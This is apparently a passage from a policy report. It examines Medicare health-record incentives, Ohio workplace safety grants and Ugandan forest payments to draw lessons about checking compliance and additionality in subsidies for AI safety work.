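Doctors claimed the money by entering their own figures on a website, and the agency that runs Medicare checked few of the supporting documents. The inspector general asked for evidence from a random sample of 100 of the 250,470 doctors who had received $6.1 billion between May 2011 and June 2014, and found that 14 did not meet the requirements. The inspector estimated that $729 million, or 12% of the money, had gone to such doctors. Because the sample was small, the true share of doctors who did not meet them could be anywhere from about 8% to 22%.

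Most of these failures involved missing paperwork, which doesn't necessarily mean the doctors cheated. Six doctors could not produce a security risk assessment, four could not show that they had made a list of patients with a particular condition, and three lacked data on patient visits. (One doctor had more than one of these problems.) Another reported on 90 days of use when the rules required a full year. Only one clearly used the software too little. He saw less than 20% of his patients in places where it was available, and the rules required at least half.

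A doctor who cannot produce a security assessment may have skipped it or lost it. If an honest doctor had a 0.75% chance of losing the evidence for each of the 20 required measures, 14% of honest doctors would fail. The inspector's figure therefore mixes the detection rate with the false alarm rate, and a sponsor could not use it as either rate in the basic contract. To separate the two, someone would have to find out by other means which doctors had skipped the work.

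Perhaps more surprisingly, 86 doctors passed. Under the basic contract model, we would expect anyone who could save money by cheating to do so when there is so little checking. Many doctors may be honest. Most measures may also have had a net cost close to zero once a practice had the software, because the software could produce many of the required figures itself.

The agency replied that it already audited claims that looked risky. The inspector answered that those audits were not catching errors like these, and recommended checking a random sample as well. The inspector's own sample excluded doctors whom the agency's contractor had already audited, so it measures errors among doctors the targeted audits had not reached. An AI sponsor that inspects only suspicious firms would learn little about the rest.

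The penalty was mainly the loss of the payment, but a doctor who missed a single measure could lose all of it. Small tasks could therefore be enforced with few checks. If a security assessment cost $2,000 (an invented figure) and a doctor would lose $18,000 for skipping it, checking one claim in nine would be enough to make skipping it unprofitable, provided that every check of a doctor who had skipped it detected this. The rule is also harsh on an honest doctor who loses one document.

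Hospitals had a much lower error rate. A later audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General put incorrect Medicare payments to hospitals at $93.6 million, less than 1% of the $10.8 billion total. This may be because hospitals have compliance departments and doctors' offices do not. But earlier audits of hospitals under Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, had found mistakes in calculating the payments, which don't show whether the hospitals used the software properly.

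Even perfect compliance would not have shown that patients were safer. *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals* reports complaints that the programme rewarded "check the box" compliance, required no improvement in outcomes, and failed to spread the more advanced functions. *Association of Electronic Health Record Use Above Meaningful Use Thresholds* describes contradictory findings on patient satisfaction and no effect on spending per patient. The evidence on safety is better, but it comes mostly from comparing hospitals with full electronic records to hospitals with few or none, which also differ in other ways.

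Approved bodies tested the software before hospitals installed it, but the programme's evaluations after installation "were never effective", according to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product*. The same problem could easily occur in AI if a sponsor tests a developer's model but never checks what the software firm and the clinic do with it.

### Safety equipment in Ohio

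The Ohio Bureau of Workers' Compensation insures about two-thirds of the state's workers against injury. Since 1999 it has also given employers grants toward equipment that prevents injuries, such as lifting tables, machine guards and slip-resistant floors. Wurzelbacher, Bertke and colleagues (2014) describe the grants and measure their results in *The Effectiveness of Insurer-Supported Safety and Health Engineering Controls*.

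During the study period, the bureau paid two to four dollars for every dollar the employer contributed, up to $40,000 per grant. Its consultants inspected the workplace, reviewed five years of injury claims, helped plan the purchase, and later confirmed that the employer had installed it. The employer then reported on injuries every quarter for two years.

The grant pays three dollars for every dollar the employer spends, so an employer has to spend about $13,300 to receive the full $40,000. The grant changes the decision of employers that expect to gain between $13,300 and $53,300 from the equipment. Those that expect to gain more would buy it without a grant, and those that expect to gain less won't buy it even with the grant. ARI's proposed tax credit for AI safety research has nearly the reverse terms, with the developer paying three-quarters of the cost, so it would change far fewer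 decisions.

The study covers all 468 employers that received grants from 2003 to 2009, and counts claims by the workers whose jobs the equipment affected. Adjusted for a general decline of 11% a year, claims fell by 66% and the cost of claims per worker by 81%. Claims fell by 80% at employers with fewer than 100 staff and by 53% at larger ones.

These reductions are suspiciously large, and the study has no comparison group. Employers chose to apply, and staff at the bureau thought that applicants cared more about safety than most employers. For most of the period, an employer also needed at least one recent injury that the equipment could have prevented. This requirement could exaggerate the reductions, because an unusually bad year tends to be followed by an ordinary one. For example, a workshop that averages two injuries a year might have five in an unlucky year, apply for a grant, and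 return to two the next year. A before-and-after comparison would then show a 60% reduction even if the workshop never used the equipment.

Wurzelbacher and colleagues looked for signs of this problem, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Claims were almost flat in the two years before the purchase. After it, they kept falling through the second year, while a return to normal should happen at once. But the data can't rule out that both of the earlier years were unlucky.

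Employers themselves also reported which claims came from the affected workers, so they could have hidden failures by assigning injuries to other workers. If they had, claims by other workers should have risen, especially at small firms, but those claims did not change significantly. The study also found no fall in claims after employers installed ventilation equipment, which prevents diseases that develop slowly and rarely lead to claims within two years. If applicants had just become better at hiding injuries, claims should have fallen after these installations too.

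The equipment probably prevented many injuries, though perhaps not two-thirds of them. Wurzelbacher and colleagues advise employers to plan on the cautious end of the estimates, which is a 42% reduction for all claims together. They also suspect that the consultants' visits and regular reporting made employers pay more attention to safety in general. If so, a sponsor that copied the grants but left out the visits would get less for its money.

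The study is more informative about inspection cost than about additionality. It measures what happened after employers installed the equipment, and nobody recorded how many would have bought it without the subsidy. Inspection was easier for the bureau because a consultant who was already advising the employer could confirm the purchase by looking at the equipment, and the bureau learned about injuries from the claims it had to pay.

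As the insurer, it also kept the savings. The typical grant in the study covered 18 workers, whose claims had cost very roughly $230 per worker per year. An 81% reduction would save about $3,400 a year, so an average grant of about $21,000 would pay for itself in about six years. It might take less time, because the study counts only the early costs of each claim. If the true effect was half as large, it would take twice as long.

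A state insurer can wait to recover a grant because it keeps its customers, but a commercial insurer renews its policies every year and may lose the customer first. Wurzelbacher and colleagues suggest that a commercial insurer could require employers to repay the grant if they switch insurers after a year. An insurer that paid for safety work at an AI firm would need a similar clause.

Ohio quadrupled the budget in 2014, partly because of the study. It had since given $75 million to more than 2,500 employers, and Missouri and Texas had developed similar programmes, according to Wurzelbacher, Bertke and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Intervention Grant Programs Can Be Effective in Preventing Workplace Injuries*. Ohio could have awarded grants by lottery for a year or two during the expansion, which would have settled most of the doubts.

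### Forests in Uganda

The Ugandan programme did use a lottery. *Cash for carbon* (Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues, 2017) studied 121 villages in the west of the country, where landowners cut trees to clear fields, sell timber or pay for emergencies such as hospital bills. Public lotteries chose 60 of the villages, and for two years from 2011 to 2013 a conservation charity offered forest owners there $28 a year for each hectare of forest they left standing. An owner with the average two hectares could earn $56 a year, about 5% of the average household income.

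The study followed 1,099 owners, 564 of them in villages chosen for the programme. The researchers measured tree cover before the programme and about a year and a half into it, using satellite images detailed enough to show a single mature tree. Tree cover fell by 4.2% in villages with the programme and 9.1% in those without it. Because the villages were chosen by lottery, differences in the owners' attitudes are unlikely to explain the gap.

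Only 32% of eligible owners signed up. Most of the others had never heard of the programme or didn't understand it, and some feared that it was a trick to take their land. This lack of awareness and trust may have helped the programme by keeping out some owners who would have kept their trees anyway. Those owners had the most to gain from joining, but Jayachandran and colleagues found no sign that they joined more often. The researchers calculate that the programme would have saved no trees if the 32% who joined had been those least likely to cut them.

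Better publicity might therefore have raised enrolment and lowered additionality. Because AI firms have accountants and lawyers, they seem more likely to behave like the American farmers in Aspelund and Russo's study, many of whom took money for land they would have conserved anyway.

The charity sent monitors to make spot checks for newly cut trees and paid owners in cash at the end of each year. Owners who had broken the agreement received nothing, but faced no other penalty. By the charity's own assessment, 88% of participants kept their forest. A contract without a further penalty can work here because a check is almost certain to find any cutting. Fresh stumps are hard to hide and are still there months later, so one visit covers a long period.

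Running the programme cost more than the payments. For each tonne of carbon dioxide temporarily kept out of the air, the charity paid owners $0.20 and spent another $0.26 on monitoring, publicity and administration. The researchers estimate that the total would rise from $0.46 to $0.53 if each monitor made one check a day instead of two. The checks themselves therefore cost about $0.07, or a third as much as the payments. In the physiotherapy software example, inspections cost 1.5 times as much as the payment.

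The researchers checked whether owners had spared their enrolled forest but cut trees elsewhere. Owners had to enrol all of their main forest. The satellite images covered whole villages, so they would have shown extra cutting on other land or by neighbours who had not joined. The researchers found no evidence that owners had moved their cutting to nearby government reserves. Villages without the programme did not lose more trees if they were close to villages with it, and timber dealers did not visit them more often.

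Cutting could still have moved further away, because the region sells timber and charcoal to a national market. Sixty villages are too few to affect prices much, but a national programme might. The programme also did harm that tree cover does not measure, by making participants less willing to let others, many of them poorer, gather firewood on their land.

Whether the programme was worth the money depends on what owners did after it ended, which nobody measured. If they took four years to catch up on the cutting they had forgone, the benefits were 2.4 times the costs. If they caught up immediately, the ratio was 0.8, and if they resumed their normal pace without catching up, it was 14.8. An AI sponsor whose funding may run out should also consider what happens after payments end, since a firm that then stops testing may soon be no safer than before.

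### Why AI is harder to measure

These programmes paid for things that an outsider could see. A consultant can look at a lifting table, and an analyst can count trees in satellite images. The nearest equivalents in AI are simple controls, such as a clinic removing a former employee's access. The quality of a safety test is harder to see, like the quality of a doctor's security assessment. The inspector in the health-record programme checked only whether the assessment existed, and some doctors failed that check.

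Results are also harder to count for AI products. The employers in the Ohio study reported almost 2,000 claims in the two years before they installed the equipment, enough to show a change. Serious injuries traced to AI products are much rarer. By the usual statistical standards, a one-year trial would need about 2,300 firms in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the yearly risk of a serious injury from 2% to 1%, as in the earlier example. Few sponsors could find so many firms, so a trial would have to count common errors on fresh recordings and assume that their frequency is some guide to the frequency of rare ones.

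AI safety practices also go out of date much faster. A machine guard that works this year will probably work next year, and the bureau has to confirm its installation only once. An AI safety test covers one version of a product. If the developer releases a new model every three months, a firm whose test costs $10,000 has to spend $40,000 a year on testing, and the sponsor has to check four claims.

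Evidence also goes out of date. The Ugandan payments ended in 2013, and the results appeared in 2017. A study of AI subsidies that took as long would describe products no longer on sale. A sponsor would have to publish results within months and treat them as evidence about the form of the contract, such as whether random checks or deposits worked, because the particular test would soon be obsolete.

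The Ugandan findings on displaced cutting are the least likely to carry over to AI. Sixty villages hardly affect a national timber market, but three or four frontier developers make up most of their market. If one of them slows down in return for a subsidy, its rivals will notice, and a trial that treated those rivals as an unaffected comparison group would mismeasure the subsidy's effect. A lottery suits small deployers much better. A sponsor with 400 applicants and money for 200 could choose the recipients at random and compare their products with those of the other applicants.
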